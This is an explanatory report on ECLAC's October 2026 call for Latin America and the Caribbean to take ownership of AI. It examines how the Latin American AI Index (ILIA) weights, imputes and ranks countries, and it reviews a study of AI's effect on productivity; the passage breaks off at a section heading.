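# ECLAC's call for Latin America and the Caribbean to take ownership of AI

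## What ECLAC said in October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), a United Nations body based in Santiago, Chile, urged the region's countries to take greater ownership of artificial intelligence (AI). It made the call at the launch of the fourth Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, after its Spanish initials), which it publishes with Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). ILIA gives each of 20 countries a score out of 100 for its AI infrastructure, research, use and governance.

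The fullest English account of the call is the Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026). ECLAC says the region needs AI to address its main development problems because competitiveness increasingly depends on technological capability. Internet connections remain essential, but they are no longer enough, even with wider access to AI tools. The tools will do little for productivity unless countries also join up their infrastructure, data, skilled people, research and public institutions.

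A year earlier, ECLAC's press release for the third edition, *Latin America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), led with the speed of adoption. The rest of its headline already listed investment, talent and governance as problems, and in 2026 ECLAC put those problems first.

### The two institutions

The United Nations founded ECLAC, one of its five regional commissions, in 1948. ECLAC's staff study the region's economies, publish statistics and recommendations, and host meetings where ministers negotiate common positions. José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, a Costa Rican economist, is the executive secretary.

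ECLAC can advise governments but cannot bind them. In April 2026, for example, it hosted a regional forum on sustainable development, convened by governments, which ECLAC (2026) describes as a way to forge agreements and share experience. The delegates approved conclusions and recommendations in which, according to IISD, a think tank that covers environmental and development negotiations, they recognised each country's primary responsibility for its own sustainable development. The "must" in ECLAC's October call is therefore a recommendation, which will take effect only if a finance ministry or parliament decides to act on it.

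The index is largely the work of CENIA, a Chilean research centre. ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025) credits CENIA with preparing the third edition in collaboration with ECLAC, with support from a digital cooperation project between the European Union and the region. That edition, *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025), carries both institutions' names, and the first of its seven coordinators, Álvaro Soto, is CENIA's founding director. CENIA also leads the collaboration behind Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America.

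### The launch

The launch lasted a full day at ECLAC. TeleSemana (2026), a telecommunications news site, reported a morning of talks on infrastructure, geopolitics, natural resources and investment. At these talks, according to the site, ECLAC and CENIA urged the region's countries to pool their efforts and avoid depending on the technology giants. Pablo Barceló, a principal investigator at CENIA, said the region is much more mature than it was four years ago but still has important gaps.

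The invited speakers differed on what the region should do next. Ximena Lincolao, Chile's science minister, said her government was looking at other parts of the industry that Chile might enter, including semiconductors, given its natural resources and mining tradition. "We should have started earlier," she said. Mexico also plans to produce semiconductors, according to Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA para superar armadilha* (2026).

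Raúl Katz, a former research director at Columbia University's Institute for Tele-Information, was more cautious. Katz thought data centres raised harder questions of profit and investment than the development of AI tools did, and that the region did not yet have the scale for the data-centre business. Katz saw the region's people as its real contribution, but added that universities have not updated their courses and do not train the professionals the industry will need. Katz's proposed remedies included short courses of the kind Google already offers and more university teaching outside the big cities.

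Claudia Gintersdorfer, the European Union's ambassador to Chile and its representative to ECLAC, asked how to guarantee that AI serves people. She called a rights-centred approach a political choice and offered European cooperation on connectivity and emerging technologies.

ECLAC uses the word *apropiación* for what chip production, data centres, better university courses and human rights have in common, although they do not form a single programme.

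### What "ownership" means

ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives the original Spanish phrase, which is that the region should "avanzar en la apropiación" of AI. This literally means "advance in the appropriation", which in English sounds like taking something without permission. But in Spanish, *apropiarse* of a technology means to make it one's own, learning it well enough to adapt it to one's own purposes. The English reports use "ownership" in the same sense as a manager taking ownership of a project.

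That translation loses a second, financial meaning. In economics, appropriating value means ending up with the proceeds. ECLAC plainly intends this meaning too. At its ministerial conference in São Paulo in December 2026, it presented a document whose title translates as "From connecting to transforming: appropriation of value in the age of artificial intelligence". According to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), the conference aimed for the region to stop merely using AI and start appropriating the value it generates.

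Salazar-Xirinachs combined both meanings at the launch. Belaich (2026), in *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial*, quotes the executive secretary as saying that the challenge is to increase the region's capacity to "create, capture and distribute" the value from AI. Suppose, for example, that a farming cooperative pays a foreign company a monthly fee for software that predicts crop disease. The harvest improves, so the software has created value in the region, but the fee and the data about the fields go abroad. If a local firm builds the software instead, perhaps on top of a foreign AI model, the region captures more of the value because the wages, know-how and customer data stay, although part of the fee still leaves. Distribution depends on whether the smallest growers can afford the software or only the large estates can.

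In calling for ownership of AI, the speakers in Santiago talked about skills, data, computing and cooperation. They did not argue that states should own AI companies.

Taking ownership of AI also does not mean self-sufficiency, which ECLAC and CENIA hold that no country in the region can reach alone in technology, as TeleSemana reported. Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division for productive and business development, went further in December, telling EFE that Latin America need not be present in every link of the AI chain. It should pick the links where it has an advantage, such as applications for farming. Llinás wants countries to understand what they are buying and to use several suppliers, so that no single one can dictate terms. He calls this digital sovereignty, though it is a modest version of the idea because countries would still be customers.

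The term's weakness is that almost any digital programme can count as progress towards ownership. ILIA scores countries on enabling factors, on research, development and adoption, and on governance. It does not score how much of the value from AI a country keeps, which is what distinguishes ownership from ordinary use.

### The three development traps

The "main development challenges" in the October call are an older theme of ECLAC's. ECLAC's *Overcoming Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), a book of March 2025, sets out three of them:

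- Low capacity for growth. Economies expand slowly, and output per worker hardly rises.
- High inequality and low social mobility. Income is very unevenly spread, and children of poor parents mostly stay poor.
- Low institutional capacity and ineffective governance. Public bodies lack the means to carry out what governments decide.

ECLAC calls them traps because each helps to keep the others in place. For example, slow growth can leave the state short of tax revenue, which weakens its schools and agencies. Poor families suffer most from this because they have no private alternative. Their children then enter the labour market with few skills, which holds down productivity and keeps growth slow. A government that works on only one trap can expect the others to hold it back.

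The book proposes a digital remedy for each trap: digital technologies and AI to raise productivity; skills, connectivity and infrastructure to reduce inequality; and digital government to strengthen institutions. ECLAC describes the technology as a unique opportunity to break the cycle, though it calls the figures on AI's future economic effect preliminary. One difficulty is that the plan relies on institutions that are in short supply, which is the third trap.

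### The warning and the call for cooperation

ECLAC's executive secretary, Salazar-Xirinachs, warned that "passive incorporation" of AI "may not only deepen dependencies but even expand existing gaps and inequalities", the Jamaica Gleaner reported. Passive incorporation here means adopting finished products from abroad while skills and management stay the same and data stays scattered. The country then depends on its suppliers for prices and terms, and the domestic firms that already have money and trained staff benefit first.

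Llinás's remarks on data centres are similar, since a country could host an enormous one and still incorporate AI passively. Cheap, clean energy helps the region attract data centres, but Llinás does not want its countries to "serve only as territorial spaces" for other people's machines, and argues that they need some freedom to manage the data inside them.

The warning is a forecast of what may happen. The tone was more pessimistic by 5 December, when Jornal de Brasília reported that, according to ECLAC, Latin America is missing the chance to use AI to escape the trap of low productivity.

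Soto, the director of CENIA, proposed cooperation as the answer to the danger, above all in Latin America and the Caribbean, saying that "more than the path, it is the means". Soto also said that instruments like ILIA are "no longer a need, they are an emergency", because decisions made today will be fundamental. CENIA prepares the index, so Soto has an interest in promoting it. The case for cooperation has better support. ECLAC and CENIA name four fields in which a single country's capacity may fall short: computing, research, advanced talent, and a voice in setting international technical standards. In each, a small country gains by sharing costs or speaking together with its neighbours. Salazar-Xirinachs pointed to eLAC, the region's common digital agenda, as the framework for this cooperation, and governments adopted a new version, eLAC2028, on 2 December.

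### The three largest gaps

The index also shows where the region is furthest from the ownership that ECLAC wants. According to ECLAC and CENIA, the largest gaps are in computing capacity, business adoption of AI, and the implementation of national strategies.

Computing capacity is the supply of machines that can build and run AI models. The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers. In training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text, checks its predictions of what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each round to improve the predictions. In inference, somebody puts a question to the finished model, and the computer uses the numbers, which now stay fixed, to calculate an answer.

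Both jobs consist mostly of huge amounts of simple arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games, suit them well because they can do thousands of small calculations at once. Training a leading model ties up many thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, while producing one answer takes a few chips a few seconds. The cost of inference grows with the number of people asking.

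The difference affects how much ownership a country can afford. A ministry that could never pay to train a large model can download one whose developer has released the weights, and run it on computers in its own country. It still relies on foreign companies for the model and the chips, but its citizens' data can stay in the country and nobody can switch the service off from abroad. Katz told the audience in Santiago that the region has enough infrastructure to meet its expected inference needs until about the end of the decade. If that is right, the shortage mainly affects training.

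The second gap, adoption by businesses, is harder to close by spending on equipment. Any firm can subscribe to a chatbot, but Salazar-Xirinachs said that turning the subscription into productivity takes data, talent, management skills and policies that help firms build the technology into the way they work. Large companies are well ahead of small ones in adopting AI, so this gap adds to the inequality that concerns ECLAC. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* that even Chile, which has come first in every edition of the index, trails the European and Asian countries in this year's comparison on infrastructure, research and adoption.

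Most governments in the region have a national AI strategy or are writing one. One conclusion TeleSemana drew from the launch was that these strategies need to outlast the governments that write them. According to Corvalán, ECLAC and CENIA warn that the strategies are advancing faster than their funding.

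## How the Latin American AI index scores a country

The gaps that ECLAC and CENIA described in October come largely from ILIA, which combines data on a country's networks, chatbot users and privacy laws into one score. Most of the method is arithmetic that anyone can redo. Soto and colleagues publish the weights, the rules for missing data and a list of errors in the 2024 edition in the methodological annex to the 2025 edition. The details below come from that annex and describe the 2025 edition unless another year is given.

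### Dimensions, indicators and weights

ILIA has four levels. Sub-indicators, the lowest level, are single measurements such as the share of people with 5G coverage. Related sub-indicators make up an indicator, related indicators make up one of nine sub-dimensions, and the sub-dimensions make up three dimensions. The enabling factors dimension covers what a country needs before it can do much with AI, such as networks, machines, data and trained people. Research, development and adoption covers what scientists, firms, officials and citizens do with AI. Governance covers strategies, laws and membership of international bodies.

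The table gives each indicator's share of a country's total score, calculated by multiplying the indicator's weight by the weights of the levels above it. For example, computing is 25% of infrastructure, which is 45% of enabling factors, which are 40% of the total, so computing counts for 4.5% of the total score.

| Dimension | Sub-dimension | Indicators and their share of the total (%, rounded) |
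|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors (40%) | Infrastructure | Connectivity 9.0; computing 4.5; devices 4.5 |
| | Data | Data barometer 10.0 |
| | Human talent | AI literacy 4.8; professional training 3.6; advanced talent 3.6 |
| Research, development and adoption (35%) | Research | Research 14.0 |
| | Innovation and development | Innovation 5.3; development 5.3 |
| | Adoption | Industry 2.6; government 2.6; generative AI apps 2.6; AI web traffic 2.6 |
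| Governance (25%) | Vision and institutions | AI strategy 6.3; involvement of society 3.1; institutions 3.1 |
| | International links | Setting of standards 2.5; international bodies 2.5 |
| | Regulation | AI regulation 0.8; personal data 1.5; cybersecurity 1.5; ethics and sustainability 3.8 |

ECLAC and CENIA list computing and business adoption among the three largest gaps, but together these make up only about 7% of the score. The AI strategy indicator alone counts for nearly as much. A country could therefore make real progress on both gaps and hardly move in the ranking.

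The top-level weights seem to have stayed the same in 2026. Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026*, a report on an Argentine technology news site, gives Argentina 52.7 for enabling factors, 48.4 for research, development and adoption, and 70.3 for governance. The 2025 weights reproduce its published total:

0.40 × 52.7 + 0.35 × 48.4 + 0.25 × 70.3 = 55.6

### From a raw number to a score

Raw totals would favour big countries, so the ILIA team first divides most of them by something suitable. For the number of GPUs it uses population, for enrolments in online AI courses the workforce, and for users of AI apps the number of mobile subscribers. It then places each country on a scale between the lowest and the highest value for that sub-indicator:

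score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values. Where a lower number is better, as with the price of broadband or the delay on a connection, the score falls in a straight line from 100 as the value rises. The usual formula for this is 100 × (max − x) / (max − min).

The use of generative AI apps on mobile phones in Venezuela and Uruguay shows how a raw number reaches the total:

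1. Venezuela had 1.26 million active users and 16.01 million mobile subscribers, a share of 7.87%. Uruguay had 867,000 users and 2.54 million subscribers, a share of 34.15%.
2. Uruguay had the highest share and scored 100. Venezuela scored 23, which is what the formula gives if the minimum is zero: 100 × 7.87 / 34.15 = 23.0.
3. The team takes a simple average of the sub-indicators within each indicator. The annex lists two other measures of these apps, minutes of use and spending per user. Venezuelans who use the apps do so for 6.3 minutes a day, slightly longer than Uruguayans, but spend almost nothing on them. Venezuela's score for the whole indicator was 30.57.
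4. Adoption is the average of four indicators. Venezuela had 72.96 for industry, 13.15 for government, 30.57 for generative AI apps and 24.00 for web traffic, which average 35.17.
5. Adoption then joins research (27.55) and innovation and development (25.66): 0.40 × 27.55 + 0.30 × 25.66 + 0.30 × 35.17 = 29.27.
6. With 28.23 for enabling factors and 12.46 for governance, the total is 0.40 × 28.23 + 0.35 × 29.27 + 0.25 × 12.46 = 24.65. That put Venezuela last of 19 countries.

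If the app indicator has just those three parts, the share of app users contributed about 0.2 points to Venezuela's total and almost 0.9 to Uruguay's. Uruguay's rate of use was more than four times Venezuela's, which made a difference of about two thirds of a point. With more than 100 sub-indicators, no single measurement affects the total much. This limits the effect of one bad number, but also makes it hard to tell why a country's score changed.

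Some inputs require judgement. To count postgraduate degrees in AI, the team ran automated web searches, used language models to help sort the results and checked university pages by hand. The team usually excluded degrees whose pages did not make clear whether they specialised in AI, so a university with a poor website could lower its country's score.

### Filling in missing values

Several governments publish little data, and commercial providers often skip small markets, so the team estimates the missing values, mainly by a method called multiple imputation by chained equations. The method uses countries with complete data to model how the incomplete sub-indicator tends to vary with related ones, then predicts the missing value from that relationship. The process is repeated, and the team chooses the repetition at which the estimate looks stable and fits the other data. For example, the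 method predicts a country's missing figure for AI app users from minutes of use and spending.

To find predictors, the team looked for pairs of sub-indicators that rank countries in a similar order, using a rank correlation of at least 0.66 as a guide, a threshold it calls arbitrary. Some of the resulting pairs are odd. For example, the program uses total population to estimate missing scores for English proficiency and for science and engineering graduates. With only 19 countries, unrelated measures can produce similar rankings by chance.

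A second method fills a missing value with that of the country with the nearest income per person. A missing Cuban value would come first from Brazil. Venezuela's would come from Costa Rica, because the annex lists Venezuela's income per person at $15,943.60 for 2023, above Argentina's and Mexico's. That figure is hard to believe, and the same volume's profile of Venezuela describes deteriorating real incomes. For research spending in the Dominican Republic, the team instead matched countries by patent applications, and used Guatemala's score because the figure for the closest match, Venezuela, was too old.

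Giving every country a total requires some way of estimating missing values. But the published tables give scores to two decimal places with no margin of error, which overstates the precision of scores for countries with many estimated values.

### The 2026 ranking and its three groups

Scores sort the countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers, which ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025. Executive Summary* (2025) describes as levels of maturity. Canal-AR lists these results for 2026:

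| Group | Countries and scores |
|---|---|
| Pioneers | Chile 71.4; Brazil 68.4; Uruguay 67.0 |
| Adopters | Colombia 56.8; Costa Rica 56.0; Argentina 55.6; Peru 52.7; Mexico 52.0; Ecuador 51.8; Dominican Republic 45.1; Panama 39.3; El Salvador 37.9; Trinidad and Tobago 35.5 |
| Explorers (all below 35) | Paraguay 32.6; Jamaica 32.4; Cuba; Guatemala; Bolivia; Honduras; Venezuela |

TeleSemana puts the upper limit for the last group at 35 points and describes the group's AI ecosystems as early and severely constrained. The cutoff between adopters and pioneers is somewhere in the ten-point gap between Colombia's and Uruguay's scores.

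That gap is the clearest feature of the ranking. The boundary at 35 is much less natural. Trinidad and Tobago shares a label with Colombia, which scores 21.3 points more, but not with Paraguay, which scores only 2.9 points less. The adopters vary widely. El Imparcial's *México se posiciona en el octavo lugar de inteligencia artificial* (2026) attributes Mexico's place among them to weak research, technical development and professional training. Rodríguez (2026), in *¿Qué lugar ocupa Panamá en inteligencia artificial?*, lists similar weaknesses in Panama, which scores almost 13 points less than Mexico, and adds infrastructure and the application of national AI strategies.

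Belaich notes that the pioneers, Chile, Brazil and Uruguay, have different economic structures, so the index points to no single path to advanced AI capability. Countries can reach similar totals in different ways because the index is a weighted average, in which a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. Argentina's 70.3 for governance, for example, helps offset its 48.4 for research, development and adoption.

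### How the index changed between 2023 and 2026

The index's focus changed over its first three editions, according to *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), the English version of the third edition's main report. The 2023 edition set a baseline for how prepared the region was. It also had a chapter on how people in 12 countries talked about AI in digital media and on social networks, according to CENIA's website for that edition. In 2024 the team added countries and indicators and began to track adoption as well as preparation. The 2025 edition concentrated on adoption and human talent, with more than 100 sub-indicators for 19 countries.

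The 2025 additions included the number and power of GPUs in research computing centres, enrolments in 100 AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera, and visits to AI websites. The team used app and web data because it lacked official statistics on AI use. It also split adoption, which in 2024 had been weighted 60% to industry and 40% to government, into four equal parts. This cut the industry indicator's share of the total score from 6.3% to 2.6%.

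The 2026 edition uses 126 sub-indicators to score 20 countries, with Trinidad and Tobago newly added. According to TeleSemana, it adds the affordability of paid generative AI tools and measures computing and professional skills more broadly. Price matters because a free chatbot and a paid subscription to a leading model can differ greatly in what they do.

For the first time, the team also compared the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore, which are not included in the regional ranking. TeleSemana describes the five as prominent in the global AI value chain. They make a reasonable set of examples: Germany is a large industrial economy, Spain and Portugal share languages and history with Latin America, and Estonia and Singapore are small states known for digital government.

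All five are rich, however, and four are in the European Union. The comparison can show how far Latin America is from them, but not whether it does well or badly for its income. Malaysia, Turkey or South Africa would have been more useful for that. The set also leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading AI models come from, though a country the size of Uruguay would learn very little about what it could achieve from a comparison with either.

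### Comparing scores between years

Salazar Gaitán (2026), in *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región*, reported that Colombia had kept fourth place and gained a point since 2025. The headline describes the index as a ranking of AI adoption, but adoption made up only 10.5% of the 2025 total. The one-point gain is even less informative because the 2026 edition added a country and new sub-indicators.

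Soto and colleagues warn in a note to the country profiles that scores for 2024 and 2025 are "not directly comparable". Differences between the two years reflect both real change and changes in the method. The 5G measure changed from antennas per person in the 2024 edition to the share of people with coverage in the 2025 edition, because the earlier supplier had stopped updating its data. The data sub-dimension relies on an outside survey, the Global Data Barometer, whose questions were reorganised between editions.

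Venezuela's adoption score fell from 61.44 in 2024 to 35.17 in 2025, and about half of the fall came from the change in how the sub-dimension is calculated. With the 2024 weights, its 2025 scores for industry and government would have given 0.60 × 72.96 + 0.40 × 13.15 = 49.0. The Venezuelan profile describes the country's drop of six places as a setback and attributes it to weaker enabling factors and poor governance, without mentioning the change in method. ILIA's website likewise credits Ecuador, the Dominican Republic and Guatemala with rapid improvement, partly in data. Some of that improvement may be real, but it is impossible to tell how much from the scores.

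The 2024 edition also contained mistakes. The team traced them to manual work in spreadsheets:

- It left two measures of participation in scientific conferences out of the research score.
- It counted research a second time within innovation and development.
- A shift of cells divided Colombia's number of "unicorns", which are start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, by Chile's population, and Chile's by another country's.
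- It swapped two of Peru's scores for ethics and sustainability.

The corrections lowered every country's total and brought the regional average down from 42.08 to 39.24. The top 15 countries stayed in the same order. The team has since moved much of the calculation to code, and compares the 2025 results with the corrected figures.

The table of corrected unicorn scores still looks wrong. It gives Cuba, which has no unicorns, 39.27 points, the same as Brazil, which has 17. By the formula, Cuba should score zero and Brazil about 80. One sub-indicator can change a country's total only slightly, but such a visible error suggests that the annex needed another check. The volume states that it did not go through formal editorial review, and that its opinions are the authors' and may differ from those of the United Nations.

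Even if calculated perfectly, a country's score could change when its own performance didn't, because the formula measures each country against the others. If Uruguay doubled its share of app users to 68% and Venezuela's share stayed the same, Venezuela's score on that measure would fall from 23 to 11.5. Adding a country such as Trinidad and Tobago can have a similar effect if it sets a new highest or lowest value. ECLAC and CENIA could fix this by recalculating earlier years with the current method and fixed reference points, so that governments could see whether their own position had improved.

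### How far the ranking depends on the weights

The annex lists the weights without explaining why governance counts for 25% or why connectivity counts twice as much as computing. Other choices would be just as defensible. If the three dimensions counted equally, Argentina's 2026 score would rise from 55.6 to 57.1, because governance is its best dimension. If governance counted for half as much and the other two dimensions shared the difference in proportion to their current weights, its score would fall to 53.1.

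Only 1.2 points separate Colombia, Costa Rica and Argentina, in fourth to sixth place, and only 0.9 separate Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, in seventh to ninth. Argentina's score can vary by four points depending on the weights, though its rank would also depend on how the other countries' scores changed. The order within each group therefore means little, because it depends on the choice of weights. The ten-point lead of Chile, Brazil and Uruguay over everyone else is much less likely to depend on that choice.

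An indicator's content can matter more than its weight. In 2025 Venezuela ranked third in the region for industry adoption, scoring 72.96 against an average of 47.25, but its country profile describes AI as scarcely integrated into production, business or public institutions. The score and the description can hardly both be right, and the description is more plausible because Venezuela has the region's fewest visits to AI websites per internet user. Ethics and sustainability has a similar problem because it includes renewable energy, on which Venezuela scored 78.4. Natural resources can therefore raise the AI governance score of a country with no AI strategy.

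### What a regional score hides

A score of 100 on a sub-indicator marks the best result among the countries in the index, which may still be poor by world standards. Argentina scores 100 for conventional processor capacity per inhabitant, for example, while the five comparison countries average about 29 times as many GPUs per million people as the region, Canal-AR reports. Likewise, Chile's score of 71.4 does not measure its progress toward a fixed goal.

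Because the index divides the number of GPUs by population, an extra GPU raises Uruguay's rate 38 times as much as that of Mexico, which has 38 times as many people. The rate per person matters for access to AI apps, but it is less useful for judging whether a country can train a large model, which requires many chips in one place regardless of population. A large country with one excellent computing centre can therefore have a lower rate than a small country with a modest centre, even though only the large country could train the model.

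The index also measures how much people use AI better than it measures what they get from it. The main report on the 2025 edition acknowledges this. To avoid overly optimistic conclusions, it recommends adding measures of the quality of use, such as whether organisations can trace and explain what their AI systems do.

### The missing Caribbean

ILIA covers 20 of the region's 33 independent countries. Twelve of the 13 missing countries belong to the Caribbean Community, a bloc of mainly English-speaking states, and the other is Nicaragua. Even with Trinidad and Tobago, the index has only four island states, two of them Spanish-speaking. It leaves out Haiti, the poorest country in the Americas, and Guyana, whose oil boom has made it one of the world's fastest-growing economies.

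Coverage of the included countries is uneven. The 2025 tables have no number of internet users for Cuba, and the chart of visits to AI websites omits it. The team's published search terms for postgraduate degrees are in Spanish and Portuguese, with a few English phrases such as "machine learning" but not "artificial intelligence", which puts Jamaica at a disadvantage. Small islands would be even harder to add because so much of their data would be estimates. ECLAC's statements about Latin America and the Caribbean that rely on ILIA are mostly about Latin America.

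### Chile's first place

CENIA, a Chilean centre, prepares the index, and Chile has ranked first every year, which raises suspicion. Four of the seven coordinators of the 2025 edition work for CENIA and three for ECLAC. CENIA thanks Chile's national research agency for making projects like the index possible. The acknowledgements describe Google and Amazon Web Services as key allies in enriching the report's content. The report includes favourable case studies of both companies' products and one of CENIA's own Latam-GPT.

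The team has several safeguards. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helps to find data and check results, though the coordinators make the decisions. In August 2025 committee members attended an online presentation and then had ten days to comment on a draft, which is a short time to review more than 100 sub-indicators. Much of the raw data comes from outside suppliers, and critics can use the published weights to repeat most of the calculations, as with Venezuela above.

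The 2024 errors are some evidence against deliberate favouritism, because they understated Chile's lead over Brazil as 3.8 points instead of the corrected 5.9. Chile was the only country whose research score rose when the team restored the missing conference data. Bias could still enter unintentionally, since researchers in Santiago are likely to think first of measures that make sense in Chile, a fairly rich, well-connected country of 20 million people that does well on per-person rates.

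The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, provides a rough outside check on ILIA. It measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 edition scored 188 countries on 40 indicators in three equally weighted groups, covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. ILIA has more detail on the region, including app use and research computing, while the Oxford index compares each country with almost the whole world and includes the small Caribbean states that ILIA omits. In the 2024 Oxford ranking, Brazil came ahead of Chile. This does not prove ILIA wrong, because the two indexes measure different things, but it fits the view that both countries are among the region's leaders and that their order depends on who does the ranking and what they measure.

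## Why ECLAC wants the region to do more than use AI

ILIA ranks countries on their progress with AI but does not measure AI's effect on their economies. ECLAC's case for ownership depends on that effect and starts with the region's low productivity. ECLAC calculates in its 2025 book on the development traps that a worker in Latin America and the Caribbean needed 2.5 hours in 1950, and almost four in 2023, to produce what a worker in the United States produced in one. The region's trend growth rate fell from 5.5% a year between 1951 and 1979 to 1.6% since 2010.

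In November 2026, ECLAC estimated that the region would not regain its productivity of a decade earlier until 2029, as Aray reported in *Cepal* (2026), and it had cut its growth forecast for 2026 to 2%. The gap with the rest of the world is still widening, according to Prensa Latina's *Cepal advierte estancamiento de la productividad en la región* (2026).

### From AI to the three traps

ECLAC attributes the low-growth trap partly to the region's reliance on exporting raw materials and goods made with cheap labour, its low investment of about 20% of GDP, and its small firms' limited use of advanced technology. ECLAC expects AI to help firms lower costs, improve marketing and create new products. A fruit exporter, for instance, could use it to predict orders, sort fruit by camera and waste less of the crop. If enough firms do this, output per hour rises across the economy, and the region may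 start selling kinds of products it does not sell today.

AI's effect on inequality would be less direct. In 2024, 29% of the region's people lived in poverty, and over 55% worked informally or in low-productivity sectors. ECLAC hopes that AI will make health care and education cheaper and more personalized, and that digital firms will offer better jobs. But a tutoring program helps a poor child only if somebody pays for the device and the internet connection, and the better jobs usually require schooling that poor families have missed.

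ECLAC relies on digital government to address weak institutions. An online permit system records who handled each application and how long it took, which makes delays and bribes easier to spot. This works where somebody checks the record and can act on it.

ECLAC expects progress on one trap to help with the others because the traps reinforce each other. More productive firms can pay higher wages and more tax, which governments can spend on schools and better agencies. But employers may keep the gain as profit, and governments may spend the revenue on something else.

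### Why access is not enough

Many people in the region already use AI. In 2023, ChatGPT received 134.6 million visits a month from Brazil and 56.5 million from Germany, about the same number per person. The figures come from web-traffic data in Jung and Katz's *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2025), an economic study for ECLAC.

ECLAC's book put AI users at under 4% of the population in each of seven Latin American countries in 2023, against 22.6% in Germany. Yet Jung and Katz count about 3 million monthly visitors to ChatGPT from Chile alone, or roughly 15% of its people. Such counts can include the same person twice, on a phone and a laptop, but that hardly explains so large a difference. Lack of access therefore looks like a smaller part of the problem than the book suggested, which strengthens ECLAC's argument that access is not enough.

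ECLAC says firms' use of AI also depends on infrastructure and data, their own size, organisation and skills, and the rules under which they operate. A furniture maker with 15 employees could subscribe to a chatbot and use it to write emails on the first day. But before AI can plan production, the firm needs digital records of its orders and stock, somebody to connect the software to them, and a manager willing to change how the workshop runs. Each of these may cost more than the subscription. The Inter-American Development Bank similarly found that AI's effect will depend on skills, digital infrastructure, investment and the capacity of institutions, according to ABC Color's *La productividad regional cayó 0,4% anual* (2026).

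ECLAC's warning that the region is missing the chance to escape low productivity, which Jornal de Brasília reported on 5 December 2026, follows from this. If firms add AI without changing how they work, use can rise sharply while output per hour stays flat. The region's recent figures fit that account but don't prove it. Productivity was stagnant long before ChatGPT, and new technologies often take years to show up in national statistics. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures, but US productivity growth picked up in the following decade.

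ECLAC made the same argument in the title of its document for the December conference in São Paulo, *De conectar a transformar* ("From connecting to transforming"). 24 Horas lists four companion documents on AI adoption by companies, high-performance computing, digital skills and progress on the regional digital agenda, so ECLAC was working on most of the region's gaps at once.

### How passive use could widen the gaps

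ECLAC's first concern is the gap between countries in AI development. The region produced 1.2 AI patents per million inhabitants between 2010 and 2023, compared with 60.4 in the United States. In 2023, the United States produced 61 notable machine-learning models, China 15, and Latin America and the Caribbean one. Countries that only buy AI help fund research elsewhere, because the countries that sell it can invest their profits in the next generation.

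ECLAC's book says that the United States and China invest between 2.0% and 2.5% of GDP in AI-related research and development. This comparison is best ignored, because that share would be nearly everything China spends on research of any kind.

Gaps could also grow within each country. Large firms can spread the cost of software and specialists over more sales than small firms can, so cheap access for everybody may still help large firms most. ECLAC has warned that countries that regulate AI without building infrastructure or promoting talent will deepen the gaps, according to TeleSemana's *Gobernanza de la IA en América Latina* (2026).

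ECLAC expects AI to affect about 40% of jobs in the region, compared with about 60% of the labour force in the most advanced economies. "Affect" includes both helping workers and replacing them, so the figure doesn't show whether workers will be better or worse off. Jung and Katz offer some evidence on who gains.

### Jung and Katz's model

Juan Jung and Raúl Katz, who also spoke at the October launch, wrote their study as consultants to the ECLAC division that Marco Llinás directs, with European Union funding. They wanted to know whether AI spending had already raised GDP, and through what. Their model divides an economy's inputs into physical capital (K), skilled workers (S) and unskilled workers (N), where "skilled" means having completed higher education:

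Y = A · {α[β(e^(δK·AI) · K)^θ + (1 − β)(e^(δS·AI) · S)^θ]^(ρ/θ) + (1 − α)N^ρ}^(1/ρ)

Y is GDP, A is general productivity, AI is a country's spending on AI, and α and β set the relative importance of the inputs. The two numbers of most interest are δK, which is above zero if AI spending makes machines and buildings more productive, and δS, which is above zero if it makes skilled workers more productive. The formula has no such term for unskilled workers, so the study could not have found a direct benefit to them.

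The exponents θ and ρ describe how easily one input can replace another. A negative θ means firms need capital and skilled workers together. A ρ close to 1 means firms can easily replace unskilled workers with the combination of capital and skilled workers.

The market research firm IDC supplied the spending data, which cover servers, software and AI services from cloud companies. The data have 130 observations, one per year from 2019 to 2023 for each of 26 countries. Six of the countries are Latin American: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Jung and Katz would have preferred to use only Latin American countries but lacked the data.

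They then estimated the best-fitting values, after removing fixed differences between countries and shocks common to all of them in a given year, such as the pandemic. They found no effect on capital productivity. The effect on skilled workers' productivity was positive and statistically significant, with δS between 0.38 and 0.63 in the main estimates. Their later calculations use 0.39, which means that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI spending (US$12.8 billion) lets the same skilled workforce do the work of one 48% larger.

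Most estimates of ρ were around 0.9. With ρ at 0.93, if AI raises output by 10% and the number of workers stays the same, an extra hour of unskilled work becomes only about 0.7% more valuable. Nearly all the gain goes to skilled workers and the owners of capital. This is consistent with ECLAC's fear of wider gaps, but the evidence is weak, because when Jung and Katz used a second statistical method, their estimates of ρ were too imprecise to show whether AI replaces unskilled workers at all.

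They also tested ChatGPT separately. Using it had no significant effect on productivity over the full five years, but it had a positive effect when they looked only at 2021 to 2023. Because ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the positive result depends on a single year of real use.

### The estimated effect on GDP

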